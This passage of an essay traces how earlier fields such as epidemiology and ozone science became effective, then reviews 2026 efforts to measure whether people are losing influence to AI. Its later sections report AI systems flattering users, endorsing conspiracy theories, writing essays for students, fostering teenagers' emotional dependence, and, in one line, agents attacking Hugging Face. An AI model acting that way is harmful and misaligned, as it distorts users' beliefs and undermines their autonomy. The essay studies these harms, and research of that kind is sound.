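The shortage of outcome studies goes back to when Friedman's group began. Many people then said that designers could not work with values at all, so building a working browser sidebar counted as success. By 2021, Friedman and colleagues were asking what would count as evidence of failure and wanted researchers to start collecting failed projects as well as successful ones.

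Designers built up a shared body of techniques. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 methods, and participatory designers have held a conference every two years since 1990. But the techniques lead each project to define success in its own terms. In the Florence project of the 1980s, researchers built a system for Norwegian nurses that the hospital kept using after the research ended. One of their main conclusions was that designers have to tailor such a system to each workplace. This is good advice for a hospital, but it makes results hard to combine across projects. William Farr could compare districts because a death counted the same in each, but there is no common unit for a nurse's control over her shift and a web user's consent to a cookie.

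Researchers could still measure one value at a time. In the cookie experiment, they measured consent by changing one button and counting how many people's answers changed. Repeating the test across many websites over several years would show whether consent was becoming more or less genuine, but the results would not apply to the nurse's case.

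## Institutional conditions for a new field

Batya Friedman's team could test a browser for informed consent, yet few websites went on to ask for it properly. A good measure does not make a field effective by itself, and the more successful precedents had other advantages. Six of these recur often enough to propose as conditions, each with a test that an outsider could apply to a new field:

1. A client with authority. Some office can put a finding into effect even if the people it restricts object.
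2. A legal duty to supply data. Whoever holds the relevant records has to hand them over.
3. Long-term funding. Researchers can count on money for a decade or more.
4. A training route. Newcomers can learn the work in a recognized program and then find jobs doing it.
5. A standing assessment. Experts review the evidence on a fixed schedule for a body that has to respond.
6. An affordable remedy. Anyone powerful enough to block the change would lose little by accepting it.

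Every condition has exceptions. The dates below are approximate where a concern grew slowly.

| Precedent | Concern named | First accepted measure | First binding use | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching doctors and pupils | 1940s | Stability, 1962 | Doctors' match, early 1950s | Routine |
| Fair algorithms | 1964 | Four-fifths rule, 1978 | New York's hiring audits, 2023 | Weak enforcement, federal retreat |
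| Ozone layer | 1974 | Thickness of the layer, 1920s | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 99.5 percent of the chemicals phased out |
| Safe climate | 1970s | 2°C limit, 1996 | British carbon budgets, 2008 | Common scale, record emissions |
| Epidemic control | 1830s | Deaths by cause, about 1840 | British Public Health Act, 1848 | Routine, with gaps |
| Poverty programs | 1964 | Poverty line, 1965 | Trials required of American states, late 1980s | Leading method in development economics |
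| Cybernetic management | 1940s | About five figures per factory, 1972 | None | Ended in 1973 |
| Social indicators | 1966 | None for society as a whole | Unemployment trigger, 1970 | Single indicators only |
| Values in design | 1970 | None | Norwegian Working Environment Act, 1977 | Many methods, few outcome studies |

Doctors were using their residency match a decade before Gale and Shapley defined stability, the property that made it work. Norway gave workers a say in new technology without measuring anything. Ozone scientists were lucky to have a way to measure ozone before anyone was worried about its loss, so only 13 years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol.

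### Clients and their reasons for wanting numbers

In 1848 Parliament created the General Board of Health, an early client for mortality statistics. The board could impose a local health authority on any district where annual deaths averaged more than 23 per 1,000 people over seven years. It could therefore use figures from William Farr's office to impose a reform that local taxpayers opposed. In the cases of the doctors' match, New York's schools and the ozone treaty, there was also one body that could adopt a result for everyone.

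Scientists without such a client have tried to police themselves. In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and proposed safety rules for recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different sources. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that their meeting was a small part of a much longer process. The National Institutes of Health based its guidelines for the researchers it funded on these proposals. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, then held public meetings twice a week for months and passed an ordinance stricter than the federal rules. The city later became a center of the biotechnology industry.

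A willing client gives a field influence but can also keep a bad measure in use, so the field needs some other check on whether it is right. Police departments and employers took up the polygraph, or lie detector, because it looked scientific. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found only limited evidence that the device worked and estimated that American employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to screen staff.

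The historian Theodore Porter concluded in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials use numbers to defend themselves when their own authority is weak. In the 1850s, British actuaries were secure in their profession and told Parliament that no fixed rule could replace their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers had less freedom because railroads, power companies and rival agencies attacked its choice of dams. It responded by developing increasingly strict rules for comparing costs and benefits.

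This argument fits the antipoverty officials of the 1960s, who ran new programs that Congress distrusted, but it fits atmospheric chemists badly, because they used numbers long before anyone challenged them. It also implies that an AI company nobody can overrule has little reason to have its judgment checked against an outsider's measure.

### Data and money

Farr could count deaths because the law required registrars to record them. New York's hiring law achieved much less because employers could decide whether it applied to them. Even ownership may not be enough to secure data, since the Chilean state owned the factories in Project Cybersyn and still had trouble getting daily figures from their managers.

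In the late 1980s, American welfare officials usually let a state depart from federal welfare rules only if it evaluated its new program with a randomized trial.

Ozone scientists did not have to bargain for data, because they could sample the air themselves. A field needs data that the people it studies cannot withhold, and a legal duty to disclose is one way to get it.

Long-term funding matters most where researchers have to keep measuring. British scientists took readings at Halley Bay for 28 years before they reported the ozone hole, and a three-year grant would have produced too short a record to reveal it. The Washington center for social indicators lasted only 11 years. But the negative income tax experiments were well funded and did not lead to a guaranteed income, while Gale and Shapley needed little money for their theoretical work on matching.

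### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

Alexander Langmuir, who gave disease surveillance its modern definition, needed people to do it, so in 1951 he started the Epidemic Intelligence Service at what is now the CDC. The Korean War had made Congress afraid of biological attack, and Langmuir used that fear to get money for a program that would mostly investigate ordinary outbreaks. The military draft helped him recruit, because young doctors could serve two years with him instead of in the armed forces.

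The first class had 23 members, all but one of them doctors. Officers take a short course in epidemiology and statistics, then spend two years working under supervision at the CDC or in a state or local health department. When a state asks for help with an outbreak, an officer goes there, decides what counts as a case, looks for more cases, and compares people who fell ill with people who did not.

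New officers have long practiced on an outbreak that followed a church supper in Oswego County, New York, in 1940. Investigators interviewed 75 people who had been there, 46 of whom had become ill. Of the 54 who ate vanilla ice cream, 43 fell ill, compared with 3 of the 21 who did not eat it. The relative risk is

$$\frac{43/54}{3/21}\approx 5.6$$

so people who ate the ice cream were more than five times as likely to get sick. No other dish separated the sick from the well so clearly. A doctor can learn this method in weeks, and a health department can act on the answer the same day.

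Langmuir's officers staffed the polio unit that traced the Cutter cases in 1955, and William Foege was also one of Langmuir's officers before he went to Nigeria. Many others stayed in public health and later ran the departments that requested the program's help. Canada and Thailand had started similar programs by 1980, and dozens of other countries have started them since.

Participatory designers share techniques and meet regularly, but no hospital or company has to employ one. Their experience suggests that jobs matter more to a new field than courses. Ozone research is a different kind of exception because it had no school of its own and drew on people already trained in chemistry and physics.

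The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross offered a more general account in 2005, arguing that a new scientific movement does best when respected scholars are unhappy with the existing approach, jobs and money are available, recruits can meet in places like conferences and graduate departments, and members present their ideas in terms that appeal to researchers in neighboring fields. Algorithmic fairness fits this account well, since prominent computer scientists took it up and it soon had its own conference. But it had little effect on how employers hire, and Frickel and Gross explain only how a subject becomes established in universities.

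### Assessments and affordable remedies

In the introduction to a special journal issue, Haas (1992) defined epistemic communities as networks of specialists with recognized knowledge of a policy problem who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Haas argued that governments facing a complex problem may not know where their own interests lie, so they turn to these networks to learn what causes what and which policies to consider.

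Haas used the ozone treaty as one of his examples, and it fits the theory well. Climate policy is a harder test. Scientists agree about the causes of climate change and have advised governments through the IPCC since its first report in 1990, yet emissions have reached a record high. Expert agreement is evidently not enough when the remedy is expensive. Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) adds that most research on epistemic communities has looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases, which makes it hard to know when such a community will fail.

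Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more credit to how governments organized expertise than to scientific discoveries. By the mid-1980s, ozone science had been disputed for a decade. Parson thinks an international assessment published in 1986 mattered more than the ozone hole, whose cause was still in dispute, because the assessment gave negotiators a common projection of what continued growth in CFCs would do. After 1987, the Montreal Protocol also set up panels in which industry engineers assessed substitutes. The limits gave companies a reason to find replacements, the panels reported what was now possible, and governments tightened the limits again.

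DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them in about five years if regulation created a market. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Substitutes became affordable partly because governments had started to require them, so a field without a cheap remedy today may still get one.

Relying on industry's knowledge can also lead to errors, as when the treaty's technical experts badly underestimated the leaks from feedstocks. Organized pressure, as well as low cost, can overcome powerful opponents. Norwegian employers accepted a law on workers' participation because the unions were strong, even though it limited managers' control.

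### Field-building and the fields nobody remembers

Foundations often try to create fields. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety, wanted to know whether this works. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) found that funders had tried most of the obvious methods, such as conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centers, and that these often worked.

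His most thorough case was bioethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that American medical societies preferred to avoid, and theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full time. Foundations and other funders spent perhaps $10 to $20 million on the first centers through the end of the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent of schools did by 1984. Meanwhile, courts and government commissions needed experts on the subject, and bioethicists were already available.

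European medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there gained much less influence than in America. The contrast suggests that funding helped American bioethicists gain influence because no other group wanted responsibility for medical ethics.

Muehlhauser also describes how the law professor Henry Manne spread the economic analysis of law by teaching economics to law professors and judges. By 1990, about 40 percent of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. Like Langmuir, he put people who understood his field into positions where they could use it. Neoliberalism spread for decades with the help of big business, which stood to gain from its policies. That strategy may fail for ideas that do not benefit such wealthy backers.

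Two fields in Muehlhauser's survey grew very slowly: cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom with tiny machines). Their supporters sought publicity before they had done much technical work and disparaged established scientists, who shut them out. This may explain the slow growth, but the ideas may also have been too weak, and Muehlhauser says he cannot tell which explanation is right.

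He acknowledges that he skimmed many of his sources, chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research and partly because good histories existed, and could not establish what would have happened without the funding. His cases also show more clearly whether a field grew than whether it did any good, since people still argue about whether bioethicists improved medicine.

Choosing cases that have good written histories favors fields that succeeded. Suppose 100 groups try to start a field and 10 succeed, 9 of them with long-term funding. If 45 of the 90 failures also had long-term funding, the success rate was 17 percent with it (9 of 54) and 2 percent without it (1 of 46). If 81 of the failures had it, the rate was 10 percent either way and funding made no difference. A historian who studies only the ten successes would see nine funded fields in both cases and could not tell whether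 funding helped.

The same problem weakens the case for all six conditions. Cybersyn and the social indicators movement are failures to compare with the successes, but both are famous enough to have archives and books about them. A proposal that never got its first grant leaves almost no trace. A better test would start with every new research program that a large funder supported in, say, 1995 and record which conditions each program met before looking at how it turned out.

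### Society-level AI research in late 2026

Two organizations founded in the autumn of 2026 focus on the effects of AI on society. The first, the DeepMind Institute, opened in September. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) lists its directors as Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, co-founders of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google president. According to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026), its founders want broad debate that leads to a consensus on how society should respond to artificial general intelligence. One of the institute's opening essays evaluates eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption.

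The DeepMind Institute describes its essays as "conversation starters" that do not represent Google's official view. Its directors are among the few people who could act on a finding about Google's AI, and they could presumably get data unavailable to outsiders. But Google has no duty to respond or release anything, and other companies have even less reason to. Google is also both the client, in the sense of the first condition, and the party that a finding might restrict.

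Kapoor and colleagues launched the other organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in November as an independent nonprofit. They plan to measure particular benefits and harms of AI, study disruption in labor markets and propose ways to reform institutions. They will also test how well AI agents handle long, open-ended tasks such as research, and repeat the tests regularly as models improve. The results could become a useful long-term record.

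STABL can test any model a company sells, but it cannot make the company show how people use the model, and no government has to answer its reports. The closest precedent for a right of access is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A similar right for AI services would help a small nonprofit more than any single grant.

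Funding is the condition closest to being met, though much of it depends on AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient Giving already supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that has a $36 million grant and helped investigate the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Funding for outside scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with the value of those companies. Some other funding is less exposed to their value, such as the $500 million that the Associated Press reported a coalition of foundations, including Ford and Mellon, pledged in 2025 for AI work centered on people.

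A few public bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, employ researchers on AI's effects on society. But there is no program like Langmuir's, with officers whom a school district or labor ministry can call in when something seems wrong. Such a program would need clients who ask for help and a method that newcomers can learn quickly, and neither exists yet.

Assessments are further along. The AI100 study published its first report in 2016 and its third in 2026. The third covers the effects of AI on science, business and society (Winter 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*). In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which reports annually to a meeting of governments. Unlike the ozone assessments, neither AI assessment feeds into a treaty that governments can tighten.

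Nobody has a concrete plan for keeping people influential, so nobody can yet say whether doing so is affordable. DuPont resumed its search for CFC substitutes once it expected governments to limit CFCs, but AI companies do not currently expect a comparable limit on how far their products replace people in making decisions.

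## Present attempts to measure human influence

Limiting how far AI may replace people in making decisions would require measuring how much influence people still have. Nobody can measure that directly yet, but several groups have proposed indicators, and some already publish figures on narrower questions, such as how much work people hand over to AI.

### Proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would measure how much popular content people still create, how common and how deep relationships with AI are, and how well AI can persuade people or invent ideologies. For politics,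 they would examine AI's role in courts, policymaking and security agencies, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. They would use the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand the law.

Some of these indicators need work. Most taxpayers found tax law confusing long before AI, so confusion about laws is not in itself evidence that AI has reduced human influence. Counting the decisions made mainly by AI also requires a rule for shared decisions, such as when a model drafts three options and a manager picks one.

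*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects more broadly that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost control of it, or they may be building exactly what they want, only faster.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. That ratio does not measure who is directing whom. A more informative finding is that even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

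The forum post suggests better evidence, such as interviews, people's reports of feeling disempowered, tests of whether they can predict what a system will do, and checks on whether they merely rubber-stamp AI decisions. Suppose an official approves benefit decisions that an AI recommends, and a tester slips 50 clearly wrong ones into her queue. If she stops only 5 of them, her approval is a formality. A reply to the post points out that such tests tend to cover the mistakes that are easiest to imagine, and that an institution may ignore a correct warning for fear of liability.

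For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use its model Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often came from reorganizing jobs around AI. Unlike a count of AI users, interviews can reveal who makes the decisions after such a reorganization.

### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people do with Claude. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* sampled conversations continuously, whereas earlier editions used a single week. Software sorted the conversations by what they produced and rated how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Building a website, for example, leaves Claude much more to decide than translating a document.

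People delegated more in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than in its chat and office products, by an average of 0.37 points. About two-thirds of this gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and sense of meaning. Delegating may have strengthened their position, or people who already felt secure may have been more willing to delegate. The sample is also unusual, since about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with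 4 percent of American workers.

Of the measures in regular use, the autonomy score comes closest to the count of AI decisions that Kulveit and colleagues want. But it covers only the conversation itself. Someone who generates a blog post from one prompt might have held the view it expresses for years, or might publish it without reading it, and the score doesn't capture the difference. The index also leaves out rival companies' models and everyone who does not use AI.

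### Stanford's economic indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), launched in June, combines a payroll dashboard, a tracker of twelve economic signals and a collection of surveys on AI adoption. The payroll data come from 25,000 American firms. In November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, these firms employed 4.6 million of the workers studied. Economists rank more than 730 occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect, then track employment by age.

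Among workers of all ages, the difference is modest. Employment has grown by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed fifth and grown by 2.0 percent in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, summarize the gap in one number. By June 2026, employment of young workers had fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10 percent in the rest. Since

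$$\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.81,$$

young people in exposed occupations were about 19 percent below where they would have been if they had kept pace. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline has continued since. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reports that in July employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower than a year before, the 34th month of decline in a row.

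Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* also covers only firms with five years of payroll history, so it misses jobs at new companies.

Other data are mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment among the most exposed new graduates initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both results could be right, because a graduate who takes a lower-paid job is not unemployed.

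Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* monitors twelve signals for evidence of explosive growth driven by AI. For each signal, it uses data up to 2019 to simulate how much the value could have changed since then through ordinary fluctuations. A current value higher than those in 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one higher than those in 95 percent counts as strong evidence. On July 1, 2026, six signals were neutral, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

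Six of the twelve signals came out mild or strong, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance alone. However, the signals are related, and the simulations hold each signal's trend flat from 2010, so a series that merely keeps rising can count as evidence. The lab chose this design because it treats a persistent trend as informative. Both strong signals, capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, were continuing long upward trends.

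Capital's share of income is directly relevant to gradual disempowerment because income that goes to capital does not go to wages, but how to interpret it depends on who owns the capital. If every citizen held an equal stake in AI companies, a rising capital share would reduce ordinary people's spending power much less than if a few investors owned them all. The payroll dashboard is also limited, since it can show whether employers still need young programmers but not whether those who have jobs influence what their companies do.

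### Harmful patterns in conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in individual conversations with Claude. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

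Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature, against their own values. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm, from none to severe. They used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. On a set that people had also rated, more than 95 percent of the model ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe."

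Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software. The most common way of distorting beliefs was flattery, in which Claude confirmed what the user already thought.

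Some conversations showed that harm had already happened. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and others regretted sending messages it had written for them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had taken distorted actions in 0.018 percent. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chat to say they regret what they did. Unlike an incident database, this method does not depend on anyone reporting the harm.

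Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trained its models only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. The finding also makes users' reported satisfaction a less reliable check on any measure of influence.

The definition leaves out most of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Under it, even a prisoner can be empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her own values. Everyone could lose their jobs and political influence without any change in these rates. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment is more structural and permanent than what they measure. They suggest that the two could be connected if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well.

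ImpactBench, released in October 2026 by the MIT Media Lab and partners at two California universities, tests how models treat simulated users. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the team assembled 809 measures of behavior from 26 existing benchmarks and ran ten models through 48,540 conversations. That comes to six conversations per measure for each model. A second AI plays the user and keeps pressing the model to see whether its good behavior lasts.

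The models showed the desired behavior in 69 percent of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behavior in only 53 percent of the tests for harm. They did worst at protecting learning and skills, where they avoided harm in 16.3 percent of tests. In one conversation, a model first asked a stressed student for her own ideas, then gave her a finished essay a few turns later. Models were also 20 percentage points more likely to encourage emotional dependence when the simulated user was a teenager.

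Anyone can read the transcripts behind an ImpactBench grade and propose new measures, so outsiders can dispute the results in detail. But unlike the trials of AI tutors, which measured what students learned, ImpactBench measures only what models do. It also tests one model with one simulated user at a time, so it cannot detect harms that arise only when many people, models and institutions interact.

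### Empowerment as channel capacity

Computer scientists have a formal definition that applies to influence itself. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to later states of the world. This is the largest amount of information that a choice of action, $A$, can carry about the resulting state, $S'$:

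$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')=\max_{p(a)}\sum_{a,s'}p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$, and $p(s'\mid a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows. The maximum is over all possible distributions $p(a)$.

Suppose a tenant can apply for any of four apartments and always gets the one she picks. If she is equally likely to choose each, her probability of getting any given apartment is 1/4 before she applies and 1 after she applies for it. Each logarithm is $\log_2 4$, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

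Now an AI system assigns the apartments and ignores her application. The probabilities are the same whatever she asks for, so every logarithm is $\log_2 1$ and her empowerment is 0. It stays at 0 even if the system always gives her the apartment she would have liked best. Empowerment therefore measures a loss of control that satisfaction surveys would miss when people are served well.

If a system follows her choice half the time and otherwise picks one of the four apartments at random, she gets the one she asked for with probability 0.625 and each of the others with probability 0.125. Her empowerment is then about 0.45 bits, less than half of the 2 bits she would have if the system always followed her choice.

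The definition doesn't account for the value of the choices, so four shades of wallpaper count as much as four careers. It also doesn't account for whether people understand what their choices do. In an example from the forum post on measuring disempowerment, a person with a remote control for the universe is not particularly empowered if nobody tells her what the buttons do.

Researchers have tested the idea mainly in games and simulations. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues found that people landed a simulated spacecraft successfully more often when helped by software designed to preserve their empowerment. Doing the same calculation for a voter would require knowing the probability of every political outcome given each action she might take.

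### Adding up people's power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure for whole groups in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). It is based on goals rather than raw outcomes. For each of many goals a person might have, they estimate her chance of achieving it, given her limited reasoning and how others are likely to behave. They combine these chances into a score, $X$, that favors reliability, so certainty of achieving one goal counts for more than an even chance at each of two.

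To combine people's scores, they use a formula that penalizes inequality. In a simple version, the total for two people is

$$U=-\left(\frac{1}{X_1}+\frac{1}{X_2}\right)$$

If both have a score of 8, $U$ is −0.25. If one has 15 and the other 1, $U$ falls to about −1.07, even though the scores still add up to 16. An AI trying to raise $U$ would therefore raise it most by helping the person with the least power. In a small simulated world, a robot trained this way learned to fetch a key, unlock a door for a person and get out of her way, without being told where she wanted to go.

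Even a fair total of individual scores can misrepresent what people control together. For example, a committee of three that chooses between two budgets by majority vote always controls one yes-or-no choice, or 1 bit. If the vote splits two to one, either member of the majority could have changed the result alone, so the individual scores add up to 2 bits. If the vote is unanimous, no single member could have changed the result, so the scores add up to 0.

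Gains in private choice can also hide a loss of shared control. Suppose everyone in a town of 1,000 goes from one television channel to sixteen, which adds 4 bits to each person's score. If AI meanwhile takes over the town's budget, hardly anyone's score falls, because hardly anyone could have changed the budget alone. The total rises by nearly 4,000 bits even though the residents have lost control of the budget. To detect this loss, researchers would have to treat the residents' votes as one joint action and measure how much the budget depends on it.

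### Thick models of value

Influence is worth having because people can use it for what they care about, and Edelman and colleagues think current methods represent what people care about poorly. A ranking of preferences can show that someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, but not whether she does so from ambition or social pressure. Written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution, can include reasons, but their form doesn't distinguish lasting values from slogans.

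Thick models of value should distinguish what a person would endorse on reflection from habits, fads and addictions. They should represent shared norms as well as individual wants, and record why a value matters so that people or machines can apply it to new situations. If a user asks for help with her health, for example, an assistant with such a model might work out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

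Edelman and colleagues propose research in five areas:

- AI systems that look after people's values as those values develop
- agents that understand and follow social norms
- negotiation systems that find agreements good for all sides
- markets that reward what people find meaningful
- regulators that can respond to the public faster

They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical," with few implementations. In the best test so far, from 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to in such a situation, and they then judged which of the resulting values were wiser. About 89 percent felt well represented by the process. This is encouraging evidence for this way of collecting values, but the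 study did not test whether a company or government would act differently if it had them.

### How close these efforts are to a field

The table compares the efforts with the requirements that measles vaccination meets. "Model" means an account of what would change the measure.

| Effort | Object | Measure | Model | Test | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index | Delegation to Claude | Autonomy score | None | Comparison with survey answers | Anthropic, economists |
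| Payroll dashboard | Jobs open to people | Employment by age and exposure | AI automates junior tasks | Comparison of occupations | Policymakers, with no duty to act |
| Twelve-signal tracker | Explosive growth | Twelve economic series | Growth theory | Comparison with past fluctuations | Economists |
| Conversation study | Sound beliefs, own values | Severity ratings | Flattery distorts beliefs | Check against human ratings | AI developers |
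| ImpactBench | Users' well-being | 809 behaviors | Assumes that behavior affects well-being | Simulated conversations | Developers, parents, regulators |
| Empowerment | Control over outcomes | Bits | Exact in simple worlds | Games and simulations | Researchers |
| Full-stack alignment | Institutions that serve people's values | None agreed | Better descriptions of values | Survey of 500 people | None yet |

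ImpactBench is the easiest to act on, because a developer can change a model and run the tests again. Empowerment comes closest to measuring the right thing, but it is the hardest to calculate for a real institution.

A benefits agency could meet all five requirements on a small scale by extending the rubber-stamp test. The object of study would be officials' control over AI recommendations, and the measure would be the share of planted errors they stop. The agency could randomly vary how many recommendations each official reviews in a day to test the idea that heavier workloads turn approval into a formality. If the results support that idea, managers could limit how many each official reviews per day.

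## Why AI-driven change may be harder to measure

A benefits agency can plant errors in officials' queues and compare officials with different workloads. Researchers who want to know whether a whole country's people are losing influence have no comparable method. They also face other difficulties, most of which earlier fields met in some form.

### Choosing a baseline

Ozone scientists judge recovery against the ozone layer of 1980, because nearly everyone wants the undamaged layer back. Human influence has no undamaged state that researchers could use as a baseline. If they chose the United States in 1900, they would be accepting as normal that most women could not vote, and if they chose 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, they would be accepting whatever influence lobbyists and monopolies had by then.

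No society can serve as a control group either. A country that banned AI would still trade with countries that used it, and its people would still read, watch and buy what AI had helped produce.

Earlier fields worked around both difficulties. William Farr did not know the natural death rate, so he used the rate in England's healthiest districts. Researchers could likewise measure how far cities fall short of those where residents' complaints most often change a decision. Atmospheric chemists could not observe a planet without CFCs, so they simulated one. But they could trust the simulation because they had measured its chemical reactions separately, and social scientists have no equally well-tested model of human influence.

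### Disputed causes

Measurements over Antarctica settled what was destroying the ozone there. No comparable evidence supports the causal chain described in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Each step is plausible, but nobody has measured how strongly one leads to the next.

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that the story also leaves out most of what people would do in response. He examines it alongside a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. He says that in both scenarios the feedback loops only make matters worse, and none slows the process.

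Jedlička describes several social processes that could redirect AI-driven change. People act on what they believe about AI, so they may turn against it over layoffs it did not cause. They also organize, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Early decisions can be hard to undo, such as the 1846 British law that settled which track width railways would use. Countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resist systems that seem to threaten their freedom. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops, which he calls a "social singularity".

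Jedlička is right that the scenarios pay little attention to organized opposition. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can use their growing wealth to shape both laws and public opinion, which is a reason to expect opposition to fail. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His alternative is hard to test because attachment and resistance push in opposite directions, so together they could explain almost any outcome. He leaves it to future research to specify when each would prevail.

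The two accounts differ even on the direction of some effects. If AI takes over more of a ministry's work, Kulveit and colleagues would expect officials to listen less to the public, whereas in Jedlička's account protests could make them listen more.

Earlier fields began measuring before they agreed on causes. Farr blamed cholera on bad air, and scientists had three explanations for the ozone hole. Researchers settled these disputes because the explanations predicted different observations, and the same approach could work here. If governments neglect citizens once they stop depending on taxes from wages, it should happen first where that revenue shrinks fastest. If public backlash against AI is the stronger effect, the places with the most layoffs should adopt the most new restrictions on AI.

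### Influence or welfare

Suppose an AI system starts setting a city's bus timetable. The average wait falls from 12 minutes to 6, but residents' requests no longer affect the timetable. If influence matters only as a means to welfare, the residents are better off. If it also matters in itself, whether they are better off depends on how much the lost influence is worth compared with the shorter wait, which bus data can't measure.

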